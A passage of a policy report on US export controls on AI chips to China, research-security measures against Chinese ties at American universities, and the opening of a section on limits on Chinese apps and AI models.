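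Trade records are a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. Because this covers only one route through one country, a total in the hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips seems plausible.

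For some time Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Quartz reported that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's BIS, contradicted him. It also described Chinese plans to install more than 115,000 restricted chips in some three dozen desert data centres.

Smuggling has weakened the controls but not eliminated their effect. Epoch's central estimate of smuggled chips is about 3% of the world's stock, or roughly what Elon Musk's company xAI had at the time. That amount matters a great deal to Chinese developers, but it would not bring them close to the largest American companies.

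### How far behind Chinese chipmaking is

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, so most analysts use it to judge whether China can replace Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, against 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much slower. Its best, the Ascend 950, does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Adjusted for speed, Huawei's expected output equals 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's equals 23 million, so Huawei would produce just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. At the extremes of Epoch's ranges, that share rises to 6%.

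Chris McGuire, a former White House official who supports the controls, reached a similar conclusion for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). He deliberately made assumptions generous to Huawei, with its output doubling from two million chips in 2026 to four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's computing output would fall from 4% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia is growing faster.

Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, which BIS cut off in December 2024. Epoch broke the 1.5 million chips down by the memory they would use:

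| Chips (Epoch AI's estimate for 2026) | Memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | A slower, more ordinary kind |
| 430,000 | Samsung stacks stockpiled before the ban, and stacks smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 | Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory |
| 80,000 | Newly smuggled stacks |

More than a third of Huawei's 2026 production depends on stockpiled foreign memory that the controls should have denied it. Epoch assumes that Huawei will use up the stockpile this year. If so, the memory ban will hurt more in 2027 than it has so far, and with Chinese memory alone Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling could raise that share, but Epoch thinks it would reach only about 11% even if smugglers supplied ten times as much memory as Chinese factories in 2028.

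Restrictions on chipmaking machines have had a slower effect. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, packs about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million in the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC ordered an extreme ultraviolet machine from ASML in 2018 and never received it, which is the clearest case of a control changing what China could do. Epoch doubts that China will have its own extreme ultraviolet machines before 2030.

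SMIC has still made large numbers of chips with older machines. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, a wafer being the silicon disc on which a factory prints chips. At most 20,000 wafers would be enough for millions of Ascend processors a month. Huawei had three factories of its own under construction, according to a report summarised by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. It has also made up for weak chips by wiring 384 of them into one system, which uses nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia equipment, according to Tom's Hardware.

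Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, cost an estimated $6.4 billion and has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Its capacity is 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

The forecasts to 2030 are less certain than the 2026 figures. Epoch expects the gap in usable memory between Nvidia and Huawei to narrow from 73 times to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese factories expand. After that, Huawei's main problem would be its slower processors, which it plans to address by stacking layers of circuitry. Epoch does not expect an Ascend chip built this way until 2030, two years after Nvidia's first.

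### The lead in AI models

The performance gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. The Stanford figures on *US vs China* show the best American model 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. The recent figure comes from Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Arena is good for measuring which model people like talking to, but it is a poor test of which can do a week of software engineering.

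Harder tests have shown a larger gap. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, found that the best American model it tested solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Epoch, which combines many benchmarks into one index, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. In November 2026, Ahmed wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

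Opponents of the controls can fairly say that China's models caught up on some measures while the rules were getting stricter. This was possible partly because Chinese companies bought H800s and H20s legally, rented chips abroad, smuggled others, and trained models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Another reason is that training one strong model takes only part of a large company's chips. American developers use the rest to run experiments and serve customers, and the benefits show up in revenue sooner than in leaderboard rankings.

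Chinese developers say that limited access to chips holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, another leading Chinese developer, usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses its overseas computing power entirely. Moonshot made this forecast after the November rule on remote access.

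The same report covers a third developer, Z.AI, which missed its planned November 2026 release date for its next flagship model. One person who described the delay blamed it partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and thought the new computing rule could push the release into 2027. The effects of the defences and the rule are therefore hard to separate. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a smaller model that it says matches others three or four times its size. Computing shortages give companies good reason to develop more efficient models.

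These accounts of Moonshot and Z.AI come from unnamed people, and companies have reasons to blame Washington for late products. Moonshot's forecast is still useful because it is specific enough to test. If the company keeps to its six-month schedule through 2027 despite losing the foreign data centres, supporters of the remote access rule will have to explain why the rule did not slow it.

### The Chinese military

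The public evidence is weakest on the controls' military aim. Nobody outside the Chinese and American governments has a good count of the chips the People's Liberation Army uses, let alone a good estimate of what it would have done with more.

The smuggling estimates suggest that the controls cannot prevent every military use of AI. Recognising targets in drone footage or searching intercepted messages might take only hundreds or thousands of chips. Even the lowest estimates put the number smuggled in 2024 at 10,000, so the Chinese government could presumably get a few thousand if it wanted them badly enough. Military customers can also get Huawei's chips before civilian customers do.

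The controls might still slow the Chinese military indirectly. If its most capable systems are adapted from commercial models, then anything that delays DeepSeek or Moonshot also delays the military. This is a reasonable argument for restricting sales to the whole country, but it is mostly the same as the argument about the AI lead. It is only as strong as the evidence above that chip shortages delay Chinese models by some months.

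### Whether selling chips keeps China dependent

The White House adviser David Sacks argued that selling chips to China preserves American leverage and gives China less reason to build its own. Defenders of the sales add that the revenue pays for American research and that Chinese substitutes will later compete with American products worldwide. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

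The leverage argument is strongest on software, because engineers write AI programs for a particular family of chips and moving them to another takes time. In 2024 Chinese companies legally received roughly a million Nvidia chips, while Huawei reportedly made about 200,000 of its comparable model, according to Epoch AI. Geopolitechs writes that the sellers fear that if Nvidia stays away, Chinese customers will grow comfortable with local suppliers, developers will commit to Chinese software, and Nvidia will be unable to return.

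Opponents of the sales think Beijing wants to replace American chips no matter which chips Washington lets it buy. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, counts the sales among the loopholes that Congress should close. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, argues that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so American sales take little business from Huawei. IFP adds that the Chinese government can create demand for Huawei's chips by restricting imports, as it already does for critical infrastructure. On this view, the sales would add to China's computing power without slowing Huawei.

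China's behaviour since 2025 is a fairly good test of what the controls have achieved. Nvidia's H20 sales in China fell to zero after Beijing told companies not to buy the chip. After BIS made H200 exports possible in January 2026, Chinese customs officials blocked the chip, with possible exceptions for university research, according to Tech Newsday's *Chinese customs blocks Nvidia's H200 imports, sources say*. By May the US government had approved several buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, but the deals had stalled. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told senators that Beijing had not let companies buy the chips because "they're trying to keep their investment focused on their own ..." (Quartz, 2026).

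In July, a growing number of buyers in China had US licences for Nvidia's H200 chips, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that Chinese officials granted case by case. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then said on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*).

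At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 96,000 H200s, about a tenth of the 879,000 that BIS had approved. The Chinese government mostly turned down the dependence on American chips that Sacks had in mind. It let some chips in but kept control of how many, which leaves Washington with little leverage.

Sacks's defenders can reply that Chinese companies did want the chips, since Beijing had to stop them from buying, and that the flood of chips their opponents feared never came. But Washington was lucky that Beijing refused. The approved chips amount to roughly 879,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly what Epoch expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. Had Beijing allowed the purchases, the licences could have doubled China's supply of new AI chips compared with Huawei's output alone.

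The sales probably would not have slowed Huawei this year or next, because it already lacks the memory to make more chips. The sellers have a better argument over a longer period. Huawei expects about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, and the market research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers would take about half of the country's high-end market (Tom's Hardware). Some of that money would have gone to Nvidia, but it will instead help Chinese suppliers pay for better chips and software.

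Whether American controls created this drive for substitutes depends on what China would have done without them. Beijing set targets for Chinese components in Made in China 2025, published in 2015, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before BIS put it on the Entity List. Chinese companies nevertheless kept buying Nvidia's chips in enormous numbers until their government told them to stop. Most likely, the policy of replacing American chips came before the controls, and the controls persuaded companies, and perhaps some officials, to take it seriously.

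### What the controls have cost

Nvidia has lost large sales in China, where customers bought almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the April 2025 ban, according to Epoch AI. But the company had more orders elsewhere than it could easily fill. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier, and licensed sales to China were about 2% of its data centre business.

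This makes it hard to argue that Nvidia needs Chinese money for research. In the same quarter, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, more than ten times what it earned from the licensed chips. However, it may have lost its position in a market that could be very large in ten years, and nobody can reliably estimate the size of that loss.

Other American companies have less to fall back on. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in 2024 that American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls together lost about $130 billion in stock market value around the announcements. They also found that the suppliers later earned less, employed fewer people and borrowed less from banks, and did not make up for the losses by finding new customers elsewhere. Stock prices reflect what investors expect, and investors may have overreacted, but the falls in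 profit and employment are harder to dismiss.

China has also retaliated. In May 2023, seven months after the first broad chip controls, Chinese regulators barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying the products of Micron, the American memory maker. In December 2024, China banned gallium exports the day after BIS restricted memory and more chipmaking machines, and within a week it had also opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia. The timing leaves little doubt that these actions were responses to the American controls.

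Rare earths, metals used in motors, missiles and electronics, are the more serious case. China refines roughly 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them and the magnets made from them, and within weeks a magnet shortage forced Ford to halt production of one model in Chicago. Beijing was responding to the tariffs Donald Trump had announced two days earlier, so it would be unfair to blame the chip controls.

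The next round did follow an export control. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. On 9 October China added five more rare earths to its export control list and required licences even for some foreign-made goods containing traces of Chinese material, much as Washington does under its foreign direct product rule. At the end of that month Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to suspend China's October rules and the US rule on subsidiaries for a year.

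The episode is the best evidence that China can make Washington withdraw a control, at least temporarily. American officials gave up a measure that would have closed a known gap in the Entity List in exchange for metals. The chip limits survived the talks, though Trump agreed to allow H200 sales a few weeks later. The extent of each government's leverage is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption in the supply of semiconductors, but the estimate doesn't account for a magnet shortage.

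## Research security and its costs

The chip controls limit what American companies can sell to China, but China also learns from American laboratories through people such as professors, graduate students and visiting scholars who work on taxpayer-funded projects. Since 2018 Washington has tried to limit this too through research security measures, which aim to stop foreign governments from improperly obtaining or influencing publicly funded research. Republicans and Democrats largely agree that scientists should disclose their foreign ties, but they agree much less about prosecuting scientists or forbidding them to work with Chinese universities.

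### Hidden contracts and military universities

Most university science is public. A 1985 directive from Ronald Reagan says that the government should classify whatever needs to stay secret and leave "fundamental research", whose results scientists normally publish, as unrestricted as possible. In most fields, American scientists have therefore been free to write papers with Chinese colleagues.

Officials first worried about scientists who hid their ties to China. Chinese government bodies run talent programmes that pay researchers abroad to bring their expertise to Chinese universities, sometimes while they hold a full-time job in the US. Joining one was generally legal, but applicants for federal grants have to declare other funding and appointments so that the agency can see whether another government is paying for the same work.

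Charles Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, is the best-known proven case. Under the Thousand Talents Plan, the most prominent of these programmes, Wuhan University of Technology agreed to pay him up to $50,000 a month and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. Meanwhile, his Harvard group received over $15 million from the Defense Department and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. Yeh's *DOJ scraps the China Initiative* describes Lieber as one of the few people who denied taking part in a Chinese programme when investigators asked them directly. Chemistry World's *What next for the US's China Initiative* reports that a jury convicted him shortly before Christmas 2021. It found him guilty of making false statements and of tax offences over the Chinese income.

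Prosecutors never accused Lieber of passing secrets to China, so his case proves concealment, not theft. He served two days in jail and six months of home confinement. In 2025 he took a post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen.

The Pentagon worries instead about Chinese universities that serve the military. Seven of them, often called the Seven Sons of National Defence, answer to the ministry that oversees China's arms industry, and many of their graduates go to work for weapons makers. In September 2025 Republicans on the China Select Committee counted about 1,400 papers from the previous two years that acknowledged Pentagon funding and had Chinese co-authors. More than half involved organisations tied to Chinese defence research. The count measures how common such work was, but because the papers were public, it is little evidence of what the Chinese military gained from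 it.

### The China Initiative, 2018 to 2022

Jeff Sessions, Trump's first attorney general, launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. He said Chinese spies were now after "research labs and universities" as well as defence and intelligence agencies. Former Justice Department officials told CBS News (*Justice Department drops China spy initiative as past target speaks out*) that the prosecutions were meant to deter academics from hiding research ties that China could exploit. In April 2021 the FBI director, Christopher Wray, told Congress that the bureau had about 2,000 open economic espionage cases leading back to the Chinese government.

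Few of these investigations produced a case against an academic. For *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021), the Los Angeles Times obtained Justice Department figures showing 12 prosecutions of people at academic institutions in almost three years, and four convictions. The government offered no evidence of economic espionage in any of the four, according to a version of the story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). Law360's *'Overheated'* later counted nearly two dozen academics charged, most over paperwork errors or alleged false statements, and found more dismissals than convictions.

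Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to go to trial. Prosecutors accused him of hiding a post at Beijing University of Technology from NASA. A 2011 law called the Wolf Amendment bars NASA from funding bilateral work with China. At the trial in June 2021, the FBI agent who led the case admitted using false information about Hu and said agents had followed him and his son for nearly two years. The jury deadlocked, and in September the judge acquitted Hu, finding no evidence that he had intended to defraud NASA. The university, which had dismissed him, later reinstated him.

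The case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, never reached trial. According to Mondaq, prosecutors alleged that he had hidden several Chinese roles from the Department of Energy, including one as an "overseas expert" for the Chinese government, and had not disclosed a Chinese bank account. Arnold & Porter's *Uncertain Future for China Initiative After It Closes Two Cases* (2022) reports that in January 2022 prosecutors told the court the government could "no longer meet its burden of proof at trial". Energy officials had reportedly told them that the department did not require Chen to disclose those roles when he applied. In Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022), Chen described the 371 days between his arrest and the dismissal of his case as "a living hell".

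Other cases shrank or collapsed too. In July 2021 prosecutors dropped charges against five Chinese researchers accused of hiding military ties on visa applications, including Juan Tang, a cancer researcher at the University of California, Davis (WilmerHale, *DOJ’s “China Initiative” Falters* (2021)). Internal documents later showed that some FBI staff had doubted the theory behind these cases. Simon Ang, an electrical engineer at the University of Arkansas, pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts, lying to the FBI. A jury convicted the Kansas chemical engineer Franklin Tao on four counts, but a judge threw out three of them in September 2022 (Robitzski, *Department of Justice Ends Controversial China Initiative*) and an appeals court reversed the fourth in 2024.

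The Justice Department's China Initiative did better against spies outside the universities. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal jet engine technology from GE Aviation. His contacts had invited one of the company's engineers to lecture at an aeronautics university in Nanjing, one of the Seven Sons. Most of the academic cases that the department brought under the same label were about forms that someone had filled in badly or falsely.

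MIT Technology Review's analysis of the whole initiative found at least 150 defendants in 77 cases, about 75% of which had not led to convictions by December 2021, according to AAJA Voices, a publication of the Asian American Journalists Association. The 75% figure makes the programme look worse than it was, because some cases were still open and some defendants were in China, out of reach. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, which critics called racial profiling. Prosecutors replied, in Inside Higher Ed, that the Chinese government's part in illicit technology transfer was unique in size and scope. The 90% figure cannot settle the question, because China's talent programmes recruit heavily among scientists of Chinese descent. The false information in Hu's case is a more serious complaint.

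Matthew Olsen, who ran the Justice Department's national security division under Biden, ended the China Initiative in February 2022. He said he had seen no sign that prejudice had driven the department's decisions, but that many people believed it treated those "of Chinese descent differently". Prosecutors could still bring such cases, under a stricter standard. In September 2024 the House voted 237 to 180 to restore the programme, mostly along party lines, unlike the lopsided China votes of 2018 to 2020. The Senate did not act.

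### The NIH investigations

The NIH's investigations affected many more academics than the prosecutions did. In August 2018 its director, Francis Collins, warned thousands of institutions that some grant recipients had failed to disclose foreign funding, shared confidential grant applications or diverted intellectual property. When NIH staff suspected a scientist, they wrote to the scientist's university. The university had to investigate and report back, knowing that the NIH could withdraw its funding.

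The journal Science reported in March 2023 that the NIH had asked universities about 246 scientists, 103 of whom had lost their jobs. More than a fifth of the 246 had been barred from NIH funding for up to four years. About 80% were Asian, and in about 90% of the cases the ties in question were to China.

Some of these scientists had serious undisclosed commitments, including second laboratories in China. But the process gave them few of the protections that a defendant has in court. The NIH could attribute firings to the universities, which could say that they were protecting their grants. Scientists who resigned quietly had no public hearings like those that exposed the weakness of the cases against Hu and Chen.

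### Disclosure and gifts

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) on 14 January 2021, the day federal agents arrested Chen. The memorandum told agencies to standardise what applicants must disclose about funding, appointments and talent programmes. It also required institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money to set up research security programmes, including measures on cybersecurity and foreign travel. The Biden administration kept the memorandum and wrote the guidance for implementing it.

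In 2022 Congress put much of this approach into law through the CHIPS and Science Act, better known for its semiconductor subsidies. The act bars federal research funding for scientists in "malign" foreign talent programmes, which impose improper terms such as requiring participants to hide the contract or hand over intellectual property. Applicants must certify that they do not belong to one. Universities with National Science Foundation (NSF) grants must report gifts and contracts worth $50,000 or more from China and a few other countries. The act also forbids agencies to target people by race, ethnicity or national origin.

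These rules fixed one problem in the China Initiative. Many of the forms scientists filled in before 2018 were vague about what counted as a foreign appointment, so honest people could get them wrong. Clear questions make it easier for scientists to comply, and they also make it easier to prove that someone lied.

An older law covers money that goes to universities themselves, which since 1986 have had to report foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more a year. A Senate investigation found in 2019 that nearly 70% of the universities that received that much from the Chinese government for Confucius Institutes had failed to report it. The government had seldom enforced the law until then. In March 2025 the House passed a bill that would lower the threshold to $50,000, and to zero for China and other countries of concern. CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign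 entities* found in July 2026 that universities were still taking money from organisations on US watch lists, and that the State Department had begun a crackdown.

### Chinese students and their visas

In May 2020 Trump issued a proclamation barring Chinese graduate students and researchers who had ties to any organisation supporting China's military-civil fusion policy. Undergraduates were exempt. By September the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas. Biden left the proclamation in place. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that it could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start American graduate programmes in science and engineering each year.

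The State Department has never published the list of universities that trigger a visa refusal, so an applicant may not learn that a degree is disqualifying until a consular officer says so. Secrecy makes the rule harder to evade, but a student with a master's degree in, say, civilian bridge design cannot check in advance or argue that the ban should not apply.

In his second term, Trump changed direction on Chinese students twice within three months. On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Two weeks later Trump announced a trade truce with Beijing that welcomed Chinese students, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000, which infuriated some of his supporters. That was more than double the roughly 266,000 then enrolled, but the White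 House said he meant two years' worth of visas and that policy had not changed.

The visas had become something to bargain with, much as the H20 chip did that summer. But whether a student poses a risk to research doesn't depend on what China agrees to do about rare earths. Trump's defenders mostly talked about money, because many universities depend on the full fees that Chinese students pay.

### From disclosure to cutting ties, 2025 and 2026

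Disclosure rules let a scientist work with a Chinese university as long as the government knows about it. In 2025 House Republicans tried to go further with the SAFE Research Act, which would have denied federal grants to researchers with broadly defined "affiliations" with hostile foreign entities. University groups and the American Physical Society opposed it, and negotiators left it out of that year's defence bill (McKenzie 2025, *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science*). The negotiators also removed two narrower bans on university contracts and defence researchers' partnerships.

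Several members of Congress tried again in May 2026 with the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act. It would bar researchers from using federal funds to collaborate with Chinese organisations on US blacklists, including by writing papers, sharing data, exchanging staff or jointly supervising students. This description comes from *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily that relays a report in Science. Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the China Select Committee, objected that overly broad legislation could stifle legitimate, unclassified research and weaken America's ability to outcompete China. In June, the conservative Daily Signal covered another bill, which would cut federal funding to universities with ties to the Chinese Communist Party (Rodriguez, *Bill to Defund Universities With CCP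 Ties Gains Momentum in Congress*, 2026).

The Pentagon already restricts research funding without the SIRA Act. In 2018 Congress told it to keep a list of risky foreign institutions, the Section 1286 list. In late 2024 Congress barred it from funding fundamental research that universities conduct with anyone on the list, unless the Pentagon grants a waiver (AAU, *FY25 NDAA Research Security Provisions*, 2024). The July 2026 list named 130 institutions (Smith, *DOW Names 130 Foreign Institutions in Updated Tech Transfer Watch List*, 2026). They included some of China's most prominent universities, according to *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) in China Daily, another Chinese state paper.

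The Pentagon then ordered 30 American universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money (Peck (2026), in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*). In October it announced that all 30 had complied, ending more than 80 ties between them. According to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026), some of these terminations were "precautionary" and involved organisations that were not on the list. Officials praised seven universities for doing more than the minimum. A university has little reason to defend a professor's joint project with a Chinese laboratory when dropping it earns praise and keeping it could endanger hundreds of millions of dollars.

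In May 2026, the White House budget office proposed rules that would give political appointees the final say on research grants (Vergano (2026), *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*). The rules would also in effect extend NASA's ban on bilateral work with China to every federal agency, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Global Times in *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026). The Post analysed 50,000 of the nearly 500,000 public comments and found that about 88% of those were negative. This is weak evidence of opposition to the China provision, because many commenters probably objected mainly to political control of grants.

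In *How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (Song, 2026), a physicist who helped discover the Higgs boson says the proposed OMB rule would have stifled that work, which took thousands of scientists from dozens of countries. A stopgap funding law with support from both parties delayed the rule from October to December. It was still a proposal on 7 December (McLean, 2026, *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say*).

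The final defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has two sections on university research. Section 221 extends the funding limit on work with certain foreign universities, a limit Congress has so far renewed a year at a time. Section 216 writes the Pentagon's research security programme into the permanent military code.

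The Senate Armed Services Committee's June version of that programme, in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), shows how far some members wanted to take it. A chemist in Oregon seeking Pentagon money for battery research, for example, would have to disclose in her proposal a paper she had written with someone at a listed Chinese university. If officials suspected that she had broken the rules, they would have to tell her and give her at least 30 days to correct the problem, and she could appeal a refusal. The text does not explain how she could correct a problem with a paper already published. Once she had the grant, she would have to report every further joint paper and certify her compliance each year.

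The Senate version would also have expanded the list of risky institutions to include everyone on the Commerce Department's Entity List, the Treasury's sanctions list and several other lists. From 2028, any university with Pentagon research funding would have needed a waiver to sign most contracts with the Chinese government or a blacklisted organisation. Senators exempted study-abroad programmes, ordinary purchases and most existing campuses in China. Negotiators had cut a similar contract ban from the defence bill a year earlier.

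### What happened to the scientists

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest study of how scientists of Chinese descent reacted to the investigations. It uses the addresses on more than 200 million scientific papers to infer when scientists of Chinese descent who had started their careers in the United States left the country. Departures rose by 75% after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China, according to a summary by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions.

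Departures were already rising before 2018, though, and Chinese universities were offering better salaries and laboratories each year. The pandemic also changed where people wanted to live. The study does not separate these causes from the China Initiative, so the 75% increase is an upper limit on the investigations' effect.

Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. *In the aftermath of 'The China Initiative'* (2023) and the Stanford summary give the main results:

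| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Feel unwelcome in the United States | Over a third |
| Feel unsafe | 72% |
| Find it harder than five years ago to recruit the best international students | 86% |
| Have considered leaving the country | 61% |
| Avoid applying for federal grants | 45% |

The researchers carried out the survey between December 2021 and March 2022 (Xinhua (2023)). During those months a jury convicted Lieber, prosecutors dropped the case against Chen and the Justice Department ended the initiative, so people responded when the subject was most in the news. Frightened people may also have been more likely to respond. Two of the researchers chaired a committee of the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, according to its *Report on Climate of Fear Among Asian-Origin Scientists and Researchers* (2023). Most China-born scientists in the country still intended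 to stay. The finding that 45% avoided federal grants may be more important, because American research also loses when scientists stay but give up federal money, and departure figures don't include them.

Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied how the NIH investigations affected scientists' work. They compared American life scientists who had written papers with Chinese colleagues before 2018 with others whose foreign co-authors were elsewhere, more than 113,000 in all. The two groups' output had moved together until 2018, but then the scientists with Chinese co-authors fell behind, especially when the researchers gave more weight to influential papers. The drop was larger in fields that had relied more on NIH money and on work with China, as one would expect if the investigations caused it. Covid is another possible cause, because China closed its borders for nearly three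 years, but the data run only to 2021 and collaboration was already slowing in 2019.

Joint papers by American and Chinese researchers have become less common across science. Zhang (2026), in *正听丨科研“全面脱钩”？荒唐且不得人心*, a commentary in Science and Technology Daily attacking the SIRA Act, cites an analysis in Nature that found the share of such papers fell 6.4% from its peak in 2017 to 2023, the largest fall for any country in the analysis. Zhang had reason to pick unflattering figures, but this one comes from a reputable journal. The figure does not show which side withdrew, and Chinese scientists also had less need of American partners as their own laboratories improved.

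American AI laboratories rely heavily on people who trained in China. Zhang cites a 2024 study by MacroPolo, an American think tank, which found that 38% of the researchers at top US AI institutions earned their first degrees in China and 37% in the United States. MacroPolo also found that the share of the world's leading AI researchers who worked in the United States fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while China's rose from 11% to 28%. Most of that change came from China keeping more of its own graduates.

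Of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there when the Carnegie Endowment traced them in late 2025. The United States has probably lost more Chinese researchers because they never came than because they left. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of about 200 DeepSeek researchers had never studied or worked outside China.

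### Whether the gains justify the costs

Supporters of tougher rules start from theft, and they can cite real cases besides Xu's. Yu Zhou and Li Chen, a married couple who worked for about ten years at a children's hospital's research institute in Ohio, stole its methods for isolating particles used to diagnose disease and set up a company in China to sell them. Both pleaded guilty and went to prison. In October 2026 Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, released more than 700 pages of records from the NSF's inspector general alongside the committee's *How to Stop China’s Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026). The records document hidden Chinese appointments and pay, and in some cases failures to disclose that went on for years at more than one institution. They undercut the claim that universities can police themselves. But most of them concern concealment, like Lieber's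 case, and the remedy for concealment is to require disclosure and punish lying. They are weaker evidence for banning openly disclosed collaboration.

Moolenaar argues that taxpayers should not pay for work with organisations the government already considers dangerous, even if researchers disclose it. The Select Committee on the CCP wants a single standard for every federal agency. A rule based on listed institutions has one advantage over the China Initiative, because it applies equally to researchers of any ethnicity and they don't have to guess how a prosecutor will interpret an old disclosure form. In practice, scientists of Chinese descent would still bear more of the burden, since they are more likely to have former classmates and teachers at Chinese universities.

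Critics reply that the lists are growing too fast to identify real dangers, and that universities will go further than the law requires. The precautionary terminations in October support the second claim. Caroline Wagner, a science policy specialist at Ohio State University whom Zhang quotes, said the SIRA Act would coerce universities into giving up existing partnerships and avoiding new ones. Critics also warn that the United States would lose track of what China is doing. By Zhang's figures, China's share of the world's research output rose from 13% to nearly 40% in 20 years. An American who stopped working with Chinese laboratories in 2005 gave up little, but in fields such as batteries and materials, where Chinese groups now publish much of the best work, the American partner may well learn more than the Chinese one.

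Neither supporters nor critics have a good estimate of what China gains from open collaboration beyond what its scientists could learn from published papers. Working side by side teaches things that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a difficult machine running. If that knowledge often reaches weapons laboratories, the case for a ban is strong, at least for the Seven Sons. The risk is much smaller when a cancer researcher writes a paper with a hospital in Shanghai, and a ban would probably make that paper worse.

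## Limits on Chinese apps, AI models and equipment

Congress, federal agencies and the states have limited what Americans may buy, install and download from China, in addition to the chip controls and research rules that limit what China can get from the United States. The limits first covered telephone equipment, then TikTok and cars, and since 2025 AI models. In each case officials worry that Beijing could order a Chinese company to hand over data or sabotage a product. They assume the company could not refuse, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work.

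### Telephone equipment and section 889

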